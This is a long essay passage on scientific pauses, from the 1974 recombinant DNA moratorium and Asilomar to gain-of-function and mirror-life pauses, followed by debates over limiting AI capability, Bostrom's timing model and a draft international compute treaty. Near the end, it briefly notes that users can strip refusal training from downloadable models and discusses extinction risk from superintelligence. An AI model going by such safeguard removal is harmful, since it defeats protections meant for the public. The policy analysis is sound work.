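In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, and join pieces from different organisms. A bacterium that takes in the joined piece copies it every time it divides, which gives researchers as many copies of a gene as they want. The bacterium may also make the protein the gene codes for, so bacteria carrying the human insulin gene might make insulin.

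The usual host for recombinant DNA was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a summer course that her laboratory planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer genes among people, and he urged Berg to stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, found that Berg saw no real danger at first. Mertz told him she would not continue the experiment, and he dropped the plan.

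In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), made the method so simple that James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, thought a child could master it. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), scientists kept phoning Berg for materials to try "some kind of horror experiment", and when he asked about the risks, he found that they had not thought about them.

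Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. By October, Cohen and Boyer had also got bacteria to copy a frog gene, with help from one of Berg's students, who had not told Berg. The following April, a committee under Berg met to decide what to do.

### What Berg's committee asked for

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

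1. Giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make a toxin, that bacteria of that kind did not already have.
2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

Everything else could continue. The committee said that joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, as the frog experiment had done, should "not be undertaken lightly", but it did not ask scientists to stop. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and it proposed an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and warned that scientists might have to postpone, or even abandon, some worthwhile work.

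The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the phrase can only mean that no breach has come to light. David Baltimore, who had signed the letter, did set aside polio studies that used the new technique. Watson also signed and soon called himself a "jackass" for doing so.

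Other signatories had a commercial interest in what would follow. Cohen had reported the method to Stanford's licensing office as an invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter came out, and Stanford applied for a patent that November, during the pause. Filing a patent did not break any promise, but Berg knew about it and worried that publicity would derail the safety talks. Yi found that most biologists in the field did not know about it when they met the following February.

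### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people from 16 countries attended, mostly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers, officials and journalists. Baltimore opened by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the technique in weapons.

That left the question of safety. Watson pointed out that nobody could measure the risks, and wanted to end the pause with or without guidelines. On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, and Berg recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience". The organizers wrote a proposal overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it in the morning.

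The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions proportional to the estimated risk.

| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard and expect it to be tiny | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | A new combination that is unlikely to make the host more harmful | Restricted access; no sucking liquids up a tube by mouth |
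| Moderate | A real chance of producing something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves; air pressure that draws air into the room; weakened bacteria |
| High | The damage could be severe | Airlocks; showers on leaving; treatment of all waste; weakened bacteria that researchers have tested rigorously |

The meeting's most original idea was for biologists to breed weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory, so that any that escaped would die. The organizers expected this to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude", though they told researchers to test the strains before relying on them. They still wanted researchers to avoid a few experiments entirely, including those with toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous germs.

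The scientists at Asilomar said that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more about the risks. They therefore left with a way to restart the work and a reason to expect looser rules later.

### Federal rules, a city council and sixteen bills

The NIH's advisory committee adopted interim rules the day after the meeting, and the agency issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines were mandatory for laboratories that took federal money but not for companies that took none.

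On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory Harvard wanted to build for this research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, credits him and a left-wing group, Science for the People, with turning a question of research policy into one of public health, which gave the city power to ban the work.

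The council imposed a three-month moratorium and set up a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony and in January 1977 recommended allowing the research with extra restrictions. The city then banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment and required all other recombinant DNA research to follow the NIH guidelines. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained to its provost that the city forbade research the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space at MIT, or as far away as New York, until their own laboratory was ready.

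Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA by 1978. Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000, and prison, for anyone who broke the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a commission made up mostly of non-scientists to license laboratories. Berg and other biologists lobbied hard against such measures, and Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill. None of the bills became law, so companies remained outside the federal rules.

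### Why the rules loosened

In 1975 the Asilomar organizers asked for research on whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, since little was known. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding DNA to the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which does badly in the human gut, would not turn it into an epidemic germ.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the danger that had led scientists to defer the second type of experiment. They worked in a high-security laboratory with polyoma, a virus that can infect mice at tiny doses. In 1979 they reported that bacteria carrying its DNA were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. Their work directly tested the fear that had stopped Mertz, though using one mouse virus in one weakened strain of bacteria could not settle the risk for every gene.

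In February 1978 Berg drafted, but never published, a revision of his 1974 letter. He wrote that more than 250 studies had shown "no indication of harm to humans or the environment". But researchers had worked under the new precautions, so the clean record could mean either that the experiments were safe or that the precautions worked.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for work with *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern, and it loosened most of the remaining rules over the next two years.

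Commercial interest grew alongside the evidence. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, the first company built on the technique, in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene, a UCSF team broke the NIH rules by using a carrier molecule that the agency had not yet approved. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who had helped found a rival company, Biogen, took some of his experiments to Porton Down, a British germ-warfare laboratory, because he feared that Cambridge's rules would delay them. Genentech's shares doubled in price on their first day of trading in October 1980, the same day Berg won the Nobel prize.

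The evidence and the money both favoured looser rules, so the record doesn't clearly show which led to them, but the dates point slightly towards the evidence. The rules were first relaxed before any of these companies had sold a genetically engineered drug, and companies had less reason than universities to press for the change because the rules did not bind them. However, most members of the NIH's advisory committee were biomedical researchers, whose own field gained from looser rules. The biologists acted much like the valley residents in the fertilizer example, who would allow another bag if they learned that their river was hardier than they had thought. They were careful maximizers, and nobody at Asilomar had suggested that there was enough genetic knowledge.

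Local rules, by contrast, spread. About ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own by 2024, and Scheffler found that companies often wanted them. Cambridge accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and when Biogen was choosing a site in 1980, the company negotiated to bring the rules back. Neighbouring towns had no rules, and Biogen thought the fight over them might still be to come. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, met so much opposition in Somerville, which had no rules, that it gave up on a site there and eventually settled in Cambridge. These local rules lasted because they suited the companies that had to follow them, as Barrett's theory of treaties would predict. They limited how much modified bacteria a company could grow, but the limit did not stop a company that wanted to grow more. In 1982 Biogen asked to build a pilot plant that would grow 100 times what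 Cambridge's rules allowed, and the plant opened a year later.

### Why the pause held

The 1974 pause had several advantages that few later ones have shared. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that the work could be kept under control because "a very tiny number of people" did it. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that cut the DNA, and scientists also depended on Berg for materials, so a newcomer who wanted to ignore the letter might have needed help from people who had signed it.

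The NIH also funded most of the American work and was about to write the rules. A biologist who defied the pause would have risked their reputation and perhaps a grant for a few months' lead. The signatories included the scientists most likely to do the experiments first, so their rivals could see that the leaders were waiting too. British biologists had their own official advice by January 1975, when a government working party reported to Parliament on similar experiments.

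Perhaps most important, everyone knew roughly when the pause would end. Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to wait until an international meeting, which Watson had suggested partly to keep the delay short. After the meeting, scientists could expect to start again with better equipment.

These conditions soon disappeared. By 1980 the NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, and companies were competing for patents. People who have since sought pauses, including through open letters on AI, have found it easier to write a letter and hold a conference than to recreate a small field with one main funder.

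The pause was therefore mostly a delay. It shows that competitors will wait for a short time when the leaders wait too. But in July 1974 the signatories accepted that some of the work might never resume, so they were willing to lose more than they did.

### What the organizers left out

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, has described three conflicting memories of Asilomar, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Some people remember it as a model of self-government, others as a needless disruption of science, and still others as an elitist exercise that shut the public out. Watson held the second view, and by 1977 he was calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

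The third view is the more serious challenge because it concerns who decides when to stop. The historian Charles Weiner objected that the meeting focused on the safety of the tools, "on the means, not the ends". GMWatch (2025), a site that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the passage. The organizers considered but did not invite Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research. Two years later, Signer told a television audience that the real issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". A society choosing enough would have to ask that question, but it was not on the meeting's agenda.

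Susan Wright, another historian, thinks the omission was deliberate. In an email published in *spineless again*, a blog post by the campaign group Biosafety Now, she argued that the conference was designed to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls, and that the organizers therefore had to keep military, industrial and medical uses out of the discussion. Berg later conceded part of the point. *Trust in Science*, a study of the later debate over editing human embryos, quotes him admitting that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

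In *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science*, Hurlbut (2025) argued that scientists who govern themselves may keep their freedom and the public's acquiescence for a while, but eventually create distrust. The evidence from Cambridge is mixed. No resident came to oppose Biogen's expansion in 1982, but when a fire alarm went off there by mistake, the fire department would not enter the building for fear of what was inside.

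Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) noted in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the treaty banning biological weapons came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had signed it and later used genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme. Since the treaty did not stop this, a statement from 150 biologists probably would not have either.

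Defenders reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. The 2025 conference that Campos helped organize at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary provides some evidence for this. It had about 300 participants from 25 countries, including ethicists, artists and indigenous organizations, and it covered weapons, AI and much else. The participants produced 27 "entreaties", each needing only 10% support. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), the scientists of 1975 had bound themselves to something the NIH could turn into rules, whereas nobody who signed an entreaty had promised to do anything. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 participants did not have one group of experiments to decide on.

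The Cambridge review board's decision also weakens the claim that scientists got their way only by excluding everyone else. The board's members were residents with no stake in the research, and they let it continue. But the board, too, treated what it called the "philosophical issues" as outside its task, so it never answered Signer's question.

Berg's opinion of the pause changed over time. In March 1977 he said on television that it had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. That year he told a senator that the affair had become "nightmarish and disastrous". In old age he was proud of it. "We bungled things," he said. "But we built some sort of edifice." In a 2008 essay in *Nature* he advised scientists at public institutions to raise such concerns early, because it is too late once company scientists dominate a field.

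### Pauses since Asilomar

Biologists and governments have called several more pauses, and some have lasted much longer than the first.

| What paused | Who called the pause | Length | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of recombinant DNA experiment, 1974 | Eleven American biologists | 7 months | Safety levels, then federal guidelines |
| Work to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | 1 year | Work resumed where governments had settled their rules |
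| US funding of work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The White House | 3 years 2 months | Case-by-case review before funding |
| US funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, 2025 | Donald Trump, by executive order | Not fully over | Ban on federal funding, July 2026 |
| Creation of mirror-image bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists | No end date | Still a request |

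The flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, after an outcry over two studies in which scientists had made H5N1 spread between ferrets. Like Berg's committee, they wanted time to explain the work and agree on safety measures. They extended the pause because governments had not finished writing their rules, and resumed the research in early 2013.

The 2014 funding pause followed a series of accidents with dangerous germs at American government laboratories. It covered experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities (gain-of-function research) if they might produce a more dangerous respiratory virus. The government let some affected projects resume early. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review by the health department, which examined only a handful of projects over the next few years.

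Officials wrote a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, Trump ordered them to replace it. Two days later, the NIH said it would not consider new grants for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June it moved to suspend existing ones, according to Reason (2025). The replacement policy was due in September 2025 but did not appear until July 2026.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that some research is too risky to undertake "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". According to Galen Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), officials now judge experiments by their possible consequences, where earlier policies relied on a list of germs. This is closer to a permanent limit than anything agreed at Asilomar. Its main tool is still federal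 money, however, which companies that pay for their own research can do without, as they could in 1976. NIH has yet to work out the details, and its notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, said that paused work would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements.

### Bacteria that nobody has made

The newest call for restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that human immune systems might not be able to fight such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not recognize it. It could then spread among people, animals and crops.

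The mirror-life scientists said that nobody should create mirror life without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Princen would call this reverse onus. Berg's committee had asked scientists to wait for an assessment of the hazards, but the mirror-life group planned no restart. One of its members, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

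Several American funders have since refused to fund attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In 2026 two non-governmental groups, one American and one Chinese, jointly called for national and international rules, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*, a newsletter on biological risks.

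So far the pause has required scientists to give up very little. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reported that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded work towards one, some as recently as 2019. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November by the research organisation RAND, think scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years. For now the pause resembles the ban on fishing in the central Arctic, which governments agreed before commercial fishing had begun there.

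Stopping earlier would mean giving up more benefits. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good drugs because they last longer in the body, and chemists already produce some. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to build, putting it within reach of more people. The World Health Organization's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists mirror genomes and mirror proteins among the possible steps towards a living organism. Scientists who want to prevent mirror life have to decide how many of those steps to give up, and drug developers have a commercial reason to keep that number low.

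## Whether there can be enough AI capability

Opponents of mirror life can name the organism they want nobody to make, but a limit on AI capability would have to fall somewhere on a scale where every step so far has been useful to somebody. AI capability also has no natural stopping point like those in diet and fishing, where a person who has eaten enough stops being hungry and a fish stock can yield only so much in a year.

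### Why it is hard to have enough

Capability, like money, is a means to many ends. Hartmann's formula, "enough of X regarding Y", works for a single task. A system that translates hotel bookings without mistakes has enough capability for that task. But people use the same system to write software, search for drugs and prove theorems, and nobody knows how much capability would be enough for some of these ends, such as curing every cancer.

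AI capability also gives an advantage over rivals, so how much is enough depends on how much they have. Computer science departments face a small version of this problem in hiring, because AI has made papers easy to write. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) reports that a group of professors want hiring committees to consider at most three of each candidate's works produced since July 2026. Under that rule, a fourth paper would not help a candidate, so three would be enough. But a better model could still improve those three, and Fortnow worries that departments may end up rewarding access to "the pricier AI models". Competition between companies or armies has no committee that can set such a limit.

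Finally, AI capability can help build more AI capability. In the fertilizer example, each bag added less to the crop than the one before, so there was a best amount for the valley to use. If using each bag also helped the farmer make the next one more cheaply, that amount would keep rising.

Even if people always want more AI capability, there could still be a stopping point if the harm from adding more rises faster than the benefit or arrives all at once. People who think there can be enough capability therefore base their case on AI's purpose or its dangers, and seldom claim that anyone will feel satisfied.

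### Enough for what purpose

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) draws on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of a larger GDP. The paper calls for "satisficing" to replace optimizing. Unlike Simon, it uses the word to mean meeting several thresholds at once, where doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another.

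Their thresholds come from the "Doughnut", the economist Kate Raworth's diagram of a floor for human needs and a ceiling on environmental damage. In their hypothetical example, AI improves health and education but worsens employment, equality, climate change and water use. Somebody adding up costs and benefits might accept this trade-off if the health gains were large enough, but it fails under the Doughnut however large they are.

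They suggest staying within the thresholds by limiting the energy that data centres use, setting "compute budgets", and heavily taxing applications that use many resources for little benefit. They prefer "tool AI", which people use to solve particular problems, to "agentic AI", which makes decisions on people's behalf. That would still allow AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the "scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed, which would explain the world without acting in it. Communities would decide together what is enough, and people would keep enjoyable work such as teaching while AI took over dull and dangerous jobs.

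These thresholds limit AI's effects and the resources it uses, so a very capable system that needed little electricity could stay within all of them. An energy cap would also loosen by itself, much as a limit on fishing days does. In the team's own data, the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubles about every 23 months. At that rate, a fixed supply of electricity would power roughly 40 times as much computation after ten years, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold computation steady.

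### Enough short of the dangerous combination

Anthony Aguirre wants to limit AI capability itself. He is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he sorts systems by whether they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| How many of the three | Examples | What he would do |
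|---|---|---|
| One | A bot that bids in auctions; a small language model; AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Allow it |
| Two | A highly capable system that answers questions on any subject but takes no action | Allow it, with great effort to manage the risks |
| All three | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines by this combination; superintelligence, which would far surpass people | Not build it, at least for now |

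He would also allow general systems up to human level, and combinations of AI and ordinary software whose workings people can follow. Systems with some autonomy would need a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other dangerous industries. He expects a large AI industry to survive, because companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised.

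Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so it can give them powerful tools instead of building machines to replace them. He admits that cures would take longer, and calls this "a real cost".

He is less sure that people can manage the tools. Today a person who wants a chemical weapon has to find chemists and persuade them to help, but a capable system might do the chemists' work without persuasion. He wrote in 2025 that such tools are "probably" manageable as long as they stay comparable in power to the best systems of the time. If that benchmark moves with each new release, it will rise like the asking price of Simon's house seller, and if it stays at the 2025 level, it already excludes systems that people use every day.

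### What more capability still buys

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that stronger systems are still producing new results. In May 2026, after an OpenAI system settled a famous problem about distances between points, the computer scientist William Gasarch suggested that such successes might be rare. Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, says this suggestion "did not age well". On 1 September he told Fortnow that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize each, and they agreed that it might take a while. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven a week later.

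*Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. Its AI solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given, so it must have failed on more than 3,300, which leaves plenty for a stronger system to try.

Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false to meet every condition in a list. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the hypothesis held that any method must take at least 2ᶜⁿ time, for some fixed *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and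 those results are now unsupported.

So far, the discovery matters greatly to theorists but hardly at all to anyone else. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the algorithm beats trying every possibility only when a formula has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Patients and shoppers would have lost nothing if a limit on AI capability had delayed this result by ten years.

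### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delay could mean losing lives as well as theorems. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

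His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everybody at once, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

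A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. In his model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, and each year of safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. If the risk is 50% and a year's work removes a tenth of it, waiting a year saves about 5% of people, which is more than die during the wait. If the risk is 10%, the same work saves only 1%, which is fewer than die during the wait. The table applies his formula to a few cases.

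| Risk of killing everyone if launched today | Risk falls by 2% of its level each year | By 10% | By 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 20 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |

With progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Many people would call that reckless. The figure is this high partly because the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5%, more than three times as much, because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. With 0.75% in the same formula, the best time to launch is when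 the risk has fallen to about 6%.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be justified if they reduced the risk of extinction and future people counted too. He also says the analysis does not, by itself, support any particular policy.

### Whether people can have enough life

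Bostrom considers the objection, which he calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. If that is right, the best time to launch is significantly later, because the old have less to gain and the young still have a full life to lose.

He rejects the view because he thinks people are picturing the illness and loneliness that now come with old age, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. These patients wanted to go on living even when they were ill, which is hard to reconcile with having had enough of life. But wanting a few more months at 80 is very different from wanting to live 1,400 years.

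### How much medicine needs superintelligence

Part of the disagreement between Aguirre and Bostrom is about what weaker systems could do for medicine. If tool AI can cure most diseases, delaying anything stronger would do little harm. Bostrom accepts this reasoning. He says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, 50 more years of safety work would carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years of waiting does now.

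He doubts that weaker systems will lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But cures designed by a superintelligence would presumably face some of the same delays, and in his model the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. Even if the benefits took ten years to arrive after launch, each year of waiting would still push them back by a year. But many of the oldest people could no longer expect to gain, because they would die before the cures reached them.

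Bostrom also argues that the best time for a pause is late in development. He expects safety to improve fastest in the months after developers have a working system, because they can then test it directly and use it to help with the research. He would move quickly until that point, then pause for a few months to a few years before using the system widely. On his account, a limit on capability now would come too early, and it might look pointless and make people less willing to accept a pause later.

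The income lost under a limit is even harder to estimate. O'Neill and colleagues collected forecasts that range from a few per cent of extra GDP over ten years to explosive growth. The low forecasts cover only models about as capable as GPT-4, which was released in 2023, so a limit at today's level would preserve the gains they predict. The loss would be whatever stronger systems would have added, which is what forecasters disagree about most.

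### Whether people already have enough

Most people use little of the AI capability on offer, so one might think that demand has run out. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day, according to *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). Frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most of them noticed no change in mental effort.

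Use is smaller still when measured in hours. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a survey in which 45% of workers used generative AI in May, up from 41% six months earlier. It took up only 6.3% of all working hours and saved an estimated 2.2% of them, or about 53 minutes per 40-hour week averaged over all workers.

Average figures do not show how concentrated the time savings from AI are. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved.

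None of this shows that people have enough AI capability, because having enough means judging that what one has is sufficient and therefore declining more. Many people who don't use AI have not learned how, and *How workers are actually using generative AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) reports that use depends heavily on a worker's willingness to learn. Others work for firms that have not changed how they operate. According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, the reported gains are larger where AI fits existing systems and managers support it. Training and better management would raise use in these cases even if no model improved.

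A better test would be to offer people a stronger system at the same price and see whether they wanted it. The sale of cheap models comes close to this, but it can mislead. A firm that picks a cheap model to sort its invoices has enough capability for invoices, and may still pay for the strongest one to write its software. Figures from O'Neill and colleagues suggest that savings of this kind go toward more capability. Between 2022 and 2024, the smallest model that could pass a set mark on a standard test of knowledge halved in size about every three months. A society that had enough would have taken the same performance for less money. But the computation used to train the leading models doubled about every five months from 2010 to 2024, and private investment in generative AI doubled about every 11 months from 2019 to 2024. Princen would expect this of efficiency, which has no stopping point.

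Spending is also imperfect evidence, because it reflects developers' hopes for future sales and fear of falling behind as well as what users want today. Still, it counts against the idea that demand for stronger systems will fade before anyone needs to limit them.

Low use suggests that a cap at today's level would take little from most workers for several years, just as the Gulf of Alaska cap takes nothing from boats that cannot catch enough to reach it. AI companies, scientists and the heaviest users would bear the losses.

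### Whether the danger can come out and the capability stay

The sulphur cap worked partly because power companies could clean their smoke and keep selling electricity. If AI's dangers are a by-product that can be removed in the same way, nobody needs to decide how much capability is enough. Bostrom's model assumes they are, since the risk falls each year while the system's abilities stay the same.

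Supporters of tool AI make a narrower version of the claim. They think the worst danger comes from systems acting on their own, so developers can leave out autonomy and keep the knowledge. Most current users would lose little. In a 2026 Gallup survey, 51% of the employees who used AI used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and only 16% for automation. Companies would lose more, because a system that can finish a job unattended saves far more labour than one that gives advice.

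It is also hard to keep a tool from becoming an agent. Anyone can write a short program that asks a question-answering system what to do next, carries out the answer and asks again. So the developer would have to control how customers use the system as well as how it works.

Other dangers come from the knowledge itself. Engineers can use a 3-SAT formula to check a chip design for faults, and an attacker can use one to search for an encryption key. If the October algorithm had been fast on formulas of ordinary size, it would have helped both, and engineers could not have removed the second use and kept the first. Companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which works somewhat like a scrubber in a chimney. But if anyone can download and modify the model, users can usually remove the safeguards, so Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what companies may release.

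Aguirre hopes that mathematics will eventually provide something more dependable. Researchers can already prove that a short program has a simple property, such as that a person can always shut it down, and he expects AI to extend such proofs to much larger programs. OpenAI published a computer-checkable proof refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the necessary skills are improving quickly. But a proof covers only a property that someone has defined, and nobody has defined "harmless" precisely enough to prove it. Aguirre's plan also depends on better proof-writing systems than he had in 2025, and the companies making the fastest progress on them are trying to build the AGI that he wants to rule out.

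## Whether a limit on AI could be measured and enforced among rivals

Aguirre wants to rule out AGI, but a company or country that stopped alone would fall behind the others. Rivals would have to stop at the same point, and each would want proof that the others had. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to write such a limit into a treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and that its numbers are guesses.

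### What the draft treaty would ban

The draft limits training compute, counted in operations (single steps of arithmetic). It also limits how many AI chips anyone may keep outside a monitored building, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it |
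| Training a new model | Less than 10²² operations | Allowed without a report |
| Further training of a model that already exists | More than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in monitored data centres |
| Running existing models | Any amount | Allowed |

The ban Scher and colleagues propose would set a limit below the amount of computation developers have already used to train AI models. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. Governments have agreed to give up existing capability before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the leading navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

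Governments would have 120 days to find every large group of chips and move it into a declared data centre. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of electricity use and reruns of operators' declared work to check that nobody was training a banned model. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, operators would have to switch them off.

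The treaty would also ban research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training a model across many scattered computers, and on faster AI chips. People could keep using today's chatbots. Developers could build systems for specific jobs, such as diagnosing disease, finding drugs or driving cars, and could get permission to exceed the limits for some of them.

The United States and China would run the treaty together, and each could veto any decision. Other countries would have to join the treaty before they could buy AI chips. Those that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, if sanctions failed, unspecified action to "disrupt" the work. The treaty might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems.

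### Better algorithms under a cap

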